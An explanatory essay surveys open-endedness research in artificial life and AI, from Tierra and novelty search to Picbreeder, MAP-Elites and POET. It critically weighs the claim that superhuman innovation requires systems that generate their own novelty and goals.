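# Open-endedness in AI and the claim that superhuman innovation needs self-directed novelty

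## Open-endedness and the claim about superhuman innovation

A system is open-ended if it keeps producing new and interesting things without end. Biological evolution and human technology are the two standard examples. Researchers first tried to reproduce open-endedness in artificial life, the field that studies living processes by simulating them on computers, and interest has since spread to mainstream artificial intelligence. Some of these researchers now think that any AI able to surpass humanity at invention would have to be open-ended, and a few have founded a company on that premise.

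Life on Earth began with something like a single cell, whose descendants over billions of years have included algae, birds and people. No stage of that history was the goal of an earlier one. Natural selection favours whatever survives and reproduces under current conditions, and new species change those conditions for others. *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) illustrates this with giraffes, whose way of life was not possible until there were trees.

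Technology differs from evolution in that individual inventors have goals. Spectacle makers ground lenses so that people could read, and the microscope later grew out of the same craft. But technology as a whole has no goal, since nobody ever drew up a list of inventions that would complete it. So "without a fixed end point" covers both evolution, where nobody holds a goal for the process, and technology, where people hold many goals and reaching one tends to raise others.

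According to *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026), which proposes its own measure, the field still lacks a rigorous definition of open-endedness. Recent AI work often starts from *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, which defines a system as open-ended if the artifacts it produces, such as programs, proofs or trained robots, stay both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The same artifacts can therefore meet the definition for one observer but not another. For example, an aerospace engineering student finds a stream of new aircraft designs surprising and can learn from them, but a mouse cannot learn from them.

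### Terms from AI research

An objective is the measure that engineers design a search or training process to increase. For a walking robot, it might be the distance covered in ten seconds.

An evolutionary algorithm applies the logic of breeding to such a problem. The engineer starts with a population of, say, a hundred programs that control the robot, and tests each one in simulation. The algorithm keeps the programs whose robots walked furthest (selection), copies them with small random changes (variation), and repeats the cycle with the copies as the next population. Stanley and colleagues observed in 2017 that most of these algorithms ran for a couple of days at most before settling on a solution or getting stuck.

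Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that perceives a situation and acts in it, to pursue an objective by trial and error. The agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned partly this way, by playing against itself with a reward for winning.

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, such as text from the internet, and then adapted to many tasks. One language model can translate a contract, write software and propose changes to the robot's controller.

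Hughes and colleagues use "artificial superhuman intelligence" (ASI) to mean a system that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. AlphaGo beat the best human players, but only at Go, so it is not ASI.

Most machine learning works toward an objective that researchers specify in advance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call this directed search. They contrast it with open-ended search, in which researchers set up the conditions for a creative process and hope that complexity and intelligence will emerge among its many products. Their precedent is evolution, which produced human intelligence even though the only pressure was to survive and reproduce.

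### Tierra

Open-ended search has its roots in artificial life. One of the earliest experiments was Tierra, a simulated computer full of self-copying programs, created by the biologist Thomas Ray. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) objected to earlier simulations because the programmer decided in advance what counted as success, and the simulator then copied the winners. He wrote that such artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection".

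He therefore wrote one program, 80 machine instructions long, that could only copy itself, and placed it in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Processor time stood in for sunlight and memory for territory. Each program received small slices of processor time in turn. Ray did not score the programs. Once the memory was about 80 percent full, a routine he named the reaper began to remove them, generally the oldest first, and sooner if their code kept producing errors. Occasional random changes to the memory and more frequent copying mistakes supplied variation.

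Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and Ray could trace how they arose. Each program marked the parts of its code with short patterns. A single flipped bit at instruction 42 turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra protected each program's memory only against overwriting, so they reproduced by running the copying routine of a full-length program nearby.

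Programs of 79 instructions then emerged that resisted the parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that got around the resistance. Programs that Ray called hyper-parasites appeared next. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returned control. It loaded the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own location and size, so the processor copied the hyper-parasite from then on. The parasites died out. In the closely related population that remained, some programs came to depend on neighbours of their own kind to reproduce, and 27-instruction "cheaters" then exploited that cooperation by sitting between them and capturing control of the processor as it passed.

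Ray had designed none of these strategies. The traits that made a program successful now depended on which other programs were around it, and Ray wrote that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions". A fitness function is the rule that scores candidates in an evolutionary algorithm. So the idea that an open-ended system must generate its own standards of success is about as old as the experiments.

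Ray described the outcome as open-ended evolution, but later work does not support this. In his longest runs, programs stayed near their original length for hundreds of millions of executed instructions, jumped abruptly to roughly 400 to 800 instructions, and then remained in that range. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's organisms in a run that favoured neither long nor short programs. The organisms grew longer but not more complex.

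Other artificial worlds had a similar problem, even when they passed a formal test. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics that track how long genetic variants persist in a population, assuming that a variant selection has not removed must be useful. Geb, a world of competing creatures built by Alastair Channon, met the highest standard on this test. Yet Stanley and colleagues remark that anyone watching these worlds saw little of interest beyond creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. Either the statistics missed something or the field had not yet clearly defined what it was looking for.

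### Four proposed conditions

The textbook ingredients of evolution are variation, heredity and selection. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, accepts that these suffice for a limited kind of evolution but denies that they produce a continuous stream of creative solutions. Soros and Stanley (2014), in *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution*, had already tried to list what else a world needs. They proposed four conditions:

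1. Individuals must meet a nontrivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce. On Earth, the criterion is a working reproductive apparatus. It stops the population from degenerating into trivial forms, and the very first individual has to meet it too.
2. New individuals must create new ways of meeting the criterion, as trees did for giraffes. A human designer could not write a ladder of tasks rich enough to continue without limit.
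3. Individuals must themselves decide where and how they interact with the world. Otherwise the designer would have to match each one to its best opportunity, including opportunities that do not exist when the run begins.
4. The way the system encodes individuals must place no ceiling on their size and complexity.

Soros and Stanley deliberately left fitness off the list. To rank individuals by merit, a designer would have to know beforehand which discoveries will lead to others. Nobody knows that, so a ranking may discard the ancestor of something valuable. Under the minimal criterion, each individual either passes or fails and is never compared with another.

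Soros and Stanley built Chromaria, a flat world of coloured creatures, to test the idea. A small neural network steers each creature away from the centre of the world, using the colours it senses beneath and ahead of it. The creature can try to "plant" itself once, and succeeds only where the colours it senses closely match its own. Successful planters reproduce, and their bodies stay where they are, so a creature of a new colour gives others a new place to plant. In the control runs, the creatures could not sense one another, only the world's coloured border and white background. Soros and Stanley ran each version five times from each of two starting creatures, for 50,000 reproductions a run. The creatures spread out and diversified in every standard run but in no control run. Their paths varied about 2.5 times as much as the control's with one starting creature and 3.4 times as much with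 the other.

That result supports the second condition on the list, at least in Chromaria, though creatures with fewer places to plant would be expected to show less variety. The experiment did not vary the other three conditions or settle whether all four together would be enough. The condition that individuals make their own decisions comes closest to later talk of AI that sets its own goals, but it is a weaker idea. A Chromarian's network determines where it plants, while the requirement to match colours was chosen by the experimenters and never changes. Stanley later allowed that a world might not need the decision-making condition if every individual could interact with every other.

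### The grand challenge

Few people outside artificial life followed this work. In their 2017 essay, Stanley and colleagues tried to change that by presenting open-endedness to a general technical readership as a grand challenge on the level of artificial intelligence itself. Their central comparison is between evolution, which they treat as a single run of one algorithm that invented all of nature, and a machine-learning program, which finishes when it has solved its problem. They thought critics who called evolutionary algorithms poor optimisers had missed the point, since the reason to imitate evolution is its inventiveness.

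They were also optimistic because the process that produces complex things may be far simpler to write down than the things themselves. A program for evolution, for example, need not be nearly as complicated as a brain. They also saw no reason why evolution in nature should be the only possible version of the process, just as bird flight is not the only possible form of flight.

The essay also argued that, at its highest level, an open-ended system has to produce new problems as well as new solutions. Lehman and Stanley had earlier devised novelty search, an algorithm that selects candidates for behaving differently from their predecessors. The essay conceded that this algorithm too eventually stops finding anything new, because a maze, for example, has only so many places to go. It also expressed doubt that anyone could measure innovation without reference to a point of view, since gears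 on a bicycle are an innovation only where there are hills and someone who wants to climb them.

They were more careful about AI than some of their successors. They reasoned that because evolution produced human intelligence, AI might turn out to require open-endedness, and that even if it did not, open-endedness looked like a good way to achieve it. They added that people also invent tasks and make things for amusement, which definitions of intelligence as problem-solving omit. The evolutionary precedent shows that an open-ended process can lead to general intelligence, but not that it is the only way.

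### The claim in three parts

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the claim without the earlier hedge, calling open-endedness an essential property of any ASI. As people now repeat it, the idea combines three claims: superhuman innovation needs endless novelty, a fixed objective cannot produce endless novelty, and therefore the system must set its own goals. Someone might accept the second claim but not the third, and want people to choose each new objective, much as inventors and their patrons have long done.

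The claim that superhuman innovation needs endless novelty is most closely associated with Hughes and colleagues. One of them, Tim Rocktäschel, led open-endedness research at DeepMind, according to NDTV's *When AI Builds AI*, before he co-founded the startup Recursive with Jeff Clune, Richard Socher and others. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Recursive said the "fastest path to superintelligence" will be AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. This is a weaker claim than saying open-endedness is necessary, and the company had published no concrete technical results when it launched in May 2026. Sakana AI, a Japanese laboratory, also models its AI for research on the way evolution builds on past discoveries.

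Stanley and Lehman are the best-known defenders of the view that endless novelty cannot come from a fixed objective. This view also explains why Soros and Stanley left fitness off their list, and Ray's remark about artificial selection anticipates it. Some writers include it in their definition of open-endedness. *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, defines open-endedness as continual invention "without a fixed objective or predefined end", which makes the claim true by definition. Hughes and colleagues' definition refers only to the artifacts and the observer, so whether a system with a fixed objective could satisfy it is a question of fact.

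**The system must set its own goals.** This idea is more loosely associated with open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues describe agents that choose which goals to pursue, citing 2022 work by Colas and colleagues, but they treat this as an extension of reinforcement learning, one of several routes they sketch. The investment firm GV, which co-led Recursive's funding, goes further. Its *Recursive Superintelligence* describes Recursive's plans for a system that learns to identify its own limitations and write its own benchmarks, the tests researchers use to measure progress. "Its own goals" can therefore mean different things. In Tierra, success came to depend on the other programs in the memory, though no program contained a representation of a goal. A system that writes its own benchmarks would contain an explicit goal and could change it.

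## Searching for novelty instead of a goal

Much of the case against fixed objectives comes from work that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley did at the University of Central Florida around 2010. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they hypothesized that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves".

A search that pursues an objective usually favours the candidates that most resemble success, even when all of them are far from it. But the things that lead to a result often look nothing like it. Humans descend from something like a flatworm, and a breeder trying to produce people from flatworms could not have chosen them by their resemblance to people. Lehman and Stanley use the term "stepping stone" for an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable. They call it "deception" when improving on the objective leads a search away from the stepping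 stones it needs. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls two fingers apart. The wearer escapes by pushing the fingers together, which at first looks like getting more stuck.

Earlier remedies included keeping the population varied so that one lineage does not take over too early, splitting a hard task into a graded series of easier ones, and setting candidates against each other in an arms race. Lehman and Stanley accept that these sometimes help. They object that the diversity methods still take their direction from the objective, that somebody must already know the steps to write the graded series, and that arms races tend to stall or cycle.

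Lehman and Stanley also argue that a process with one fixed goal cannot produce novelty endlessly. If the goal is deceptive, progress halts at a dead end. Otherwise, the process reaches the goal and innovation stops. They argue that evolution, mathematics, art and technology have kept going because none of them has such a goal. They reject reproduction as evolution's goal because large animals reproduce more slowly than single-celled creatures, so most of what people admire in evolution would count as a loss by that measure. However, their argument doesn't cover goals with no endpoint, such as walking ever farther.

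Lehman and Stanley also define "deceptive" loosely. In their definition, a deceptive problem is one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm following the objective will not solve in a reasonable time. Almost any very hard problem fits that description, so "ambitious objectives are deceptive" is nearly true by definition. The claim is informative only if someone can show that the objective itself causes the failure, by removing it and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

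### The algorithm

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, makes that test possible. It is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, except that it breeds from the candidates whose behavior differs most from what came before. One round works as follows.

1. Test each candidate and write down its behaviour as a vector, meaning a list of numbers. The researcher decides beforehand which numbers to record. For a robot in a maze they might be the two coordinates of the spot where it stopped.
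2. Compare each vector with those of the current population and of an archive of earlier behaviours. Find the k nearest, where k is a number the researcher sets by trial, and take the average distance to them.
3. Select the candidates with the highest averages and copy them with small random changes.
4. Store in the archive any behaviour whose average exceeds a set threshold, so that the search has a record of where it has been.

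The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal only so that it knows when to stop. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call the average distance sparseness, since it is high where few earlier behaviours lie nearby:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours, and dist is the researcher's chosen measure of difference. (The 2011 article starts the sum at zero, which would add an extra term. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, start it at one, as the description requires.)

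Suppose a maze's goal lies at (10, 13), just behind the end wall of a blind corridor. Three earlier robots stopped inside the corridor, at (10, 10), (10, 9) and (10, 8), and a fourth never left the start at (0, 0). Robot P then stops at (10, 11). With k = 3, its novelty score is the average distance to its three nearest neighbours, which are 1, 2 and 3 units away, so it scores 2. Robot Q stops at (4, 8), where its nearest neighbours are 6, 6.1 and 6.3 units away, so it scores 6.1. Rewarding closeness to the goal would favour P, which is 2 units from it, over Q, which is nearly 8 units away, but novelty search breeds from Q. With an archive threshold of 5, Q's position also goes into the archive, so a later robot that stops at (4, 9) scores only 4.4 instead of 6.1.

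Lehman and Stanley expected that novelty search would not spend forever on trivial variations, though in principle it could. One reason was that many different controllers produce the same behaviour. All the controllers that drive a robot into the same corner, for example, count as one. They also paired novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with tiny neural networks and adds parts over the generations. Small networks can only do simple things, so the search runs out of simple behaviours first. A two-legged robot begins by falling over. Novelty search rewards it for falling in new ways, and once those run out, about the only new thing left is to stay up for a step.

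### Mazes and a walking robot

In their main experiment, Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of NEAT that differed only in the reward. One rewarded networks for finishing close to the goal, which is the conventional fitness measure. Another rewarded them for finishing in novel positions, and a control version scored them at random. Each network controlled the steering and speed of a simulated robot, using six sensors for the distance to walls and four for the direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 test drives per run.

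| Maze | Reward | Runs that solved it (of 40) | Mean evaluations to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Novelty | 40 | 18,274 |
| Medium | Closeness to goal | 40 | 56,334 |
| Medium | Random | 21 | not given |
| Hard | Novelty | 39 | 35,109 |
| Hard | Closeness to goal | 3 | not given |
| Hard | Random | 4 | not given |

On the hard maze, then, selecting networks for closeness to the goal worked no better than scoring them at random. Novelty search also found smaller networks. On the medium maze, they averaged about 25 connections, against 67 for the networks selected for closeness. Since the algorithm was the same throughout, the reward was responsible for the worse results, at least here.

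But Lehman and Stanley had designed the hard maze to be misleading, with blind alleys that run towards the goal, so the result could be an artefact of that maze. To test this, their chapter uses 360 randomly generated mazes, with ten runs of each method on each maze. Novelty search again solved significantly more of them than either fitness-based or random selection. Lehman and Stanley also suggest that its advantage should grow as mazes get harder, but the evidence for this is weaker. They compared the intercepts of lines fitted to success rates, which shows that novelty search was ahead but not that its lead widened. Every method succeeded less often on harder mazes, and none reliably solved many mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps.

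In the walking experiment, a three-dimensional simulated biped had 15 seconds to get as far as possible, and its network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs of each method, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. More than 40 percent of the fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, as one would expect if lunging forward and falling scores well early but doesn't lead to better walking.

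However, the fitness measure used only the distance from start to finish, while the novelty measure used the robot's position at every second. Lehman and Stanley argue that including the whole path in a fitness score would have meant favouring a particular style of walking. That is fair, but the experiment still can't separate the effect of rewarding novelty, which won, from the effect of using a richer description of behaviour.

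### What the description of behaviour contributes

When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could roam the empty space outside, novelty search solved it in 5 runs out of 100. Fitness-based search solved it in 2, which was not a statistically significant difference. Novelty search rewards robots for reaching new places in the empty space, but this doesn't help them learn to navigate corridors. Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, concede that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

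A large description of behaviour does not seem to be a problem in itself. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per drive in the enclosed maze, describing its behaviour with 400 numbers, performance barely changed. Novelty search also worked when they recorded only which square of a grid the robot ended in. The worst case, a grid of 16 squares, took about three times as many evaluations but still easily beat the fitness measure. Performance did suffer when they described behaviour by closeness to the goal, with only 11 of 40 runs succeeding. That description treats two robots equally far from the goal as identical, even if one is in a blind alley and the other is halfway along the right route.

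Novelty search therefore depends a good deal on how behaviour is described, and people choose the description. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, list the descriptions used in earlier studies and observe that experimenters mostly devised them from their knowledge of the task. Doncieux and colleagues give an example of a poor choice. If behaviour were described by the direction in which the robot finally faces, a robot could achieve every possible behaviour by spinning on the spot. The robot's final position works much better, but the goal of a maze is also stated as a position, so this description includes some knowledge of the objective.

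Researchers have tried to avoid that knowledge by using generic descriptions that log a robot's sensor readings and motor commands, but these create very large spaces that have little to do with the task. Gomes and colleagues derive descriptions semi-automatically from a formal account of the task, and these did about as well as the hand-made ones. However, their weighting scheme gives more importance to features that correlate with fitness.

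Lehman and Stanley respond to the broader criticism that novelty is just another objective by arguing that an objective, in the usual sense, specifies a region of the search space where the search should end up. Novelty specifies no region and changes as the search proceeds. This seems right as far as it goes, and it is why novelty search escapes dead ends. But the choice of how to describe behavior fixes in advance what can count as new.

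Many researchers combine novelty search with an objective. Gomes and colleagues added a fitness objective because novelty search can perform poorly in spaces that are vast or have many irrelevant dimensions. When Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment in 2009 with a different algorithm, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but the solutions found by combining novelty with fitness were more exact. Lehman and Stanley themselves suggested using an objective to tune what novelty search finds.

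Woolley and Stanley are warier of restoring the objective, since a deceptive one would mislead the search again. They prefer to add a person, who looks over a set of robot behaviours, picks the promising ones, and can then request a short run of novelty search or ordinary optimisation. This system solved the mazes three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. Woolley and Stanley stress that nobody wrote down an explicit objective, though the person watching the robots presumably has some idea of where they should go.

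### Picbreeder

The idea of using human taste as the guide came from Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. A visitor saw a panel of 15 images, clicked the ones that appealed, and received a new panel of their mutated offspring (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, *Picbreeder*, 2011). Each image was produced by a small network that took the coordinates of a point and returned its shade, and NEAT let these networks grow. Visitors could publish images they liked, and others could continue breeding from them. By 2011 users had published over 7,000 images, from more than 140,000 generations of breeding. Secretan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the site's roughly 90,000 visits led to little breeding, and that the results were no match for the work of expert designers.

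Nearly all random images of this kind are featureless smears, yet users found butterflies, skulls, faces and a car. Stanley found the car himself, as he recounts in the slides of a talk (Stanley, in *The Picbreeder Experiment*). He started from another user's picture of an alien face, hoping for more alien faces, but the eyes moved down and became wheels. He would never have chosen the alien if he had been trying to make a car. The most famous image, the Skull, descended from pictures resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users who wanted a particular picture tended to find the site frustrating.

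Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, then used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept the same software and kind of network but replaced the human with a program that scored each image by its pixel-by-pixel similarity to the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images each.

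| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that matched it (of 20) | Mean generations to match | Functions in the network: original / re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 6 / 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 / 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 10 / 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 9 / – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 25 / – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 23 / – |

The human-guided lineage that led to the Skull took 74 generations of 15 images each, or roughly 1,100 images, while a failed automated run evaluated 4.5 million.

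Woolley and Stanley respond to the objection that the similarity score was a bad one by arguing that a better score would have made matters worse. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so the more accurately a program measures resemblance, the more reliably it discards them. This is a good reply, and it illustrates the argument about stepping stones better than the mazes do.

A harder objection to answer is that the experiment compares two different tasks. Picbreeder's users had to find something interesting, and there were thousands of ways to do that, while the program had to find one particular image. Similarly, a lottery produces a winner every week, but any one person named in advance is very unlikely to win. Woolley and Stanley partly concede the point in a footnote, where they remark that a human who tried to re-evolve the Skull from scratch would also find it virtually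 impossible. They propose judging such a system by whether it keeps producing interesting things. In that case, the experiment shows that this kind of search is poor at reaching a distant, specified target, but it gives no reason to think that a search without objectives would reach it.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, a 2025 paper on Picbreeder's networks, narrows the result further. It reports that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks by many small corrections, reproduces the Skull almost perfectly when the Skull is the target. So the earlier failure was due to the evolutionary method as well as the objective. However, gradient descent had the finished picture to copy, and there is no such picture for something that hasn't been invented yet.

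The paper criticizes the internal structure of the trained network as "fractured" and "entangled", whereas the network that people bred has parts that correspond to sensible features of a face. Similarly, the table above shows that even successful re-evolution produced networks two or three times larger than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, a 2026 replication of Picbreeder, used vision-language models, which process both images and text, to choose images in place of people. In the only image compared, a skull, the resulting network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it lacked the neat separation of mouth and eyes.

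### Quality diversity

Pure novelty search doesn't favor robots that walk well over robots that walk badly, which is a problem for most people who breed walking robots. The field's compromise is called quality diversity. *Quality Diversity* (2016) states the aim as a collection of candidates that behave as differently as possible, each performing as well as possible for its kind. The approach is again modeled on nature, where organisms compete hardest within their own niche. Lehman and Stanley built an early version in 2011 in which candidates competed on quality only with others that behaved similarly, and a single run produced virtual creatures with many different bodies and gaits.

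The best-known algorithm of this family is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015).

1. Choose a measure of quality, say distance walked in ten seconds, and a few features of interest, say height and number of legs. Divide the features into a grid. Ten bands of height and five possible numbers of legs give 50 cells.
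2. Generate some robots at random, test them, and put each in the cell that matches its height and legs.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy its robot with small changes, and test the copy.
4. Find the copy's own cell. If the cell is empty, the copy moves in. If not, whichever of the two walks farther keeps the place, and the algorithm discards the other.
5. Go back to step 3 until the computing budget runs out.

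A tall two-legged robot that covers one metre keeps its place even if a squat six-legged one covers nine, because they are in different cells and never compete. If a copy of a three-legged robot comes out tall, with two legs, and covers 1.5 metres, it takes the first robot's cell. Keeping the best robot in each cell thus puts the stepping-stone argument into practice, since a three-legged robot that nobody would have kept for its two-legged walking has led to a better two-legged walker.

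The finished map is useful for more than its single best entry: researchers have used one to give a robot a repertoire of gaits, so that it can switch to another when something breaks. Building the map takes a great many tests, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*. *Quality Diversity* found that on very deceptive mazes a poor choice of features can keep the algorithm from finding the best solutions at all, and recommends driving the search with several descriptions at once. Discovery systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to programs, keep loosely similar archives.

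MAP-Elites complicates the case against objectives because it preserves stepping stones even though it uses the same objective in every cell. It does not rank all candidates against each other on a single scale, and that kind of ranking looks like the real cause of failure in the maze experiments too. But MAP-Elites cannot produce endless novelty, because the engineer defines the grid beforehand. Once each of the 50 cells holds the best robot possible, the search can find nothing new.

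### From experiments to society

In 2015 Stanley and Lehman published *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book for general readers that extends the argument far beyond computing. They accept that modest goals can be pursued directly, but for ambitious ones they advise following whatever is interesting and keeping what turns up. They apply this advice to schools guided by test scores and to funding agencies that back only projects on which reviewers agree. Stanley summarizes the message in his slides as "The path to success is through not trying to succeed". He adds that you benefit when other people don't follow the path you think is right, because they will lay the stepping stones for your discoveries.

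The point about other people has decent support. Picbreeder worked because users with different tastes built on each other's pictures, and quality diversity works by keeping alternatives that a single ranking would discard. These experiments illustrate how an institution that judges everything by one measure of progress risks losing such alternatives.

The advice not to try goes well beyond the evidence. Picbreeder's users were each trying to find something they liked. Lehman and Stanley's own chapter attributes progress in mathematics, art and technology partly to "diverse and conflicting individual objectives", which supports having many goals rather than one shared goal. The objective in the mazes is also a crude stand-in for a human planner. It is a single number that nobody can revise during the run, whereas an engineer can recognise a dead end and turn back. The random mazes give little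 reason to expect novelty search to help someone who needs one particular thing, such as a vaccine against a given disease, because novelty search, like objective-based search, mostly failed when the goal was far away. Lehman and Stanley were more careful in *Abandoning Objectives*, where they wrote that they would be remiss if readers concluded that novelty search is "better".

It is also hard to say what would count against the book's thesis. The Moon landing looks like a counterexample because it was a great achievement that people planned. A defender may well be right that the stepping stones were already in place by 1961, which would make the goal less ambitious than it seemed. But if a goal counts as ambitious only when its stepping stones are missing, no successful plan could be a counterexample, and the thesis has the same weakness as the definition of deception on which it rests.

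## Programs that generate their own problems, from POET to simulated worlds

Novelty search and MAP-Elites both run out of new things to find because they vary the solutions but keep the problem fixed. In 2017, Stanley and colleagues proposed generating new problems as well. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* by pointing to the history of machine learning. Researchers pose a challenge, such as recognising photographs or playing Go, other researchers build programs that master it, and then somebody has to think of the next challenge. An algorithm that invented its own challenges, each slightly beyond what its learners could already do, would remove the wait for a person to think of one.

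AlphaGo played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did and kept presenting it with new problems. Wang and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the rules of Go never change and no amount of playing it will produce a program that can write poetry or invent mathematics. They think the environment must change too, "including ultimately the reward function". POET changes the environment but keeps a single reward function throughout.

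### POET

POET's immediate predecessor was minimal criterion coevolution, which Brant and Stanley published in 2017. It evolves mazes alongside the neural networks that navigate them. Both populations are subject to Soros and Stanley's minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test for reproduction. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes grew more complex although nothing rewarded complexity. But the algorithm didn't reward a network for getting better at a maze it had already solved. It also discarded any maze that no current network could solve, even if a little training would have been enough.

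POET adds practice by training two-legged simulated robots to cross a two-dimensional obstacle course from left to right. Each robot's neural network receives ten range-finder readings and 14 measurements of the robot's posture and motion, and controls its two hips and two knees. At every time step the robot earns 130 times the distance it has just moved forward, minus small penalties for tilting its body and using its motors. Falling subtracts 100 points and ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the robot reaches the far end with a total reward of at least 230.

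A run begins with one flat course and one randomly initialised walker. POET then repeats the following cycle.

1. Train every walker on its own course. POET tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the original towards the alterations that scored well, a method called evolution strategies.
2. At set intervals, make new courses. Any course whose walker scores 200 or more can be a parent. POET copies it and nudges some of its settings, which are the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of stairs, and the roughness of the ground. One mutation might add 0.4 to the range of gap widths.
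3. Apply the minimal criterion. POET tries an existing walker on each new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, it gives priority to courses unlike earlier ones.
4. At set intervals, try the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor outscores the resident, immediately or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.
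5. When there are too many active courses (20, in the main experiments), retire the oldest.

In one exchange between courses that Wang and colleagues describe, the first walker learned to cross flat ground in a crouch, which worked well enough that further training never changed it. At iteration 400 its course produced a child course with small stumps, and a copy of the crouching walker kept tripping over them. Over several hundred iterations the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175 POET tried this upright walker on the original flat course, where it beat the crouching walker and replaced it. After further training it scored 349, against 309 for the crouching walker given the same amount of computation. A human designer probably wouldn't have thought to add stumps to teach a robot to walk on flat ground.

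In each run, about half of the roughly 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker succeeded. Wang and colleagues also ran POET three times without transfer. Those runs covered significantly less of the space of possible courses and solved none of the "extremely challenging" ones, which exceed set thresholds for stumps, gaps and roughness all at once.

### What the comparisons with POET establish

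Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new walkers directly on them with the same optimiser, five times per course. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed to solve a course. The walkers typically moved forward until they met an obstacle and then stood still, which avoids the penalty for falling.

A hand-made curriculum was a stronger competitor. It started a walker on flat ground and raised the obstacle settings step by step towards the target course, moving on whenever the walker scored 200. This often worked for courses that exceeded one of the three difficulty thresholds, but it fell well short on courses that exceeded two or three.

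Both comparisons share a weakness with the attempt to re-evolve Picbreeder's Skull. POET had already solved every target course, while its competitors had to reach targets picked for them. Wang and colleagues accept that POET cannot guarantee reaching any particular target. The curriculum's computing budget also matched only what POET had used on the target's line of ancestors, not on everything else it was training at the time. The runs without transfer are better evidence, because neither version had a set target and Wang and colleagues compared how widely each explored. POET is therefore good evidence that a walker can learn on one problem what it needs for another, but weaker evidence that only such a process could have solved the hard courses.

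POET can produce novelty only within the settings that Wang and colleagues chose. They fixed the five kinds of obstacle, their maximum values and the reward. A mutation can make a gap wider or narrower, but it can't introduce a ladder or a door.

### Enhanced POET

In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) tried to loosen the first of these limits. They replaced the list of obstacle settings with a small neural network of the kind that generated Picbreeder's images. The network takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground, and in principle it can describe a landscape of any shape.

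That change made the old way of measuring novelty useless, since two landscapes no longer had a gap width or stump height to compare. The new measure compares courses by how the walkers rank on them. POET runs every current and archived walker on a course, clips scores that indicate plain failure or complete mastery, and converts the scores to ranks between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose walkers A, B and C rank 0.5, 0 and −0.5 on flat ground, and C walks with one leg raised. On a course full of stumps the raised leg helps, and the ranks become −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The distance between the two courses is √(1² + 0² + 1²), or about 1.4. A third course that looks different but leaves the order A, B, C has a distance of zero from flat ground, so it does not count as a new kind of challenge. POET uses these distances to score novelty as novelty search does, with k = 5. The researcher no longer has to decide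 which features of the terrain matter.

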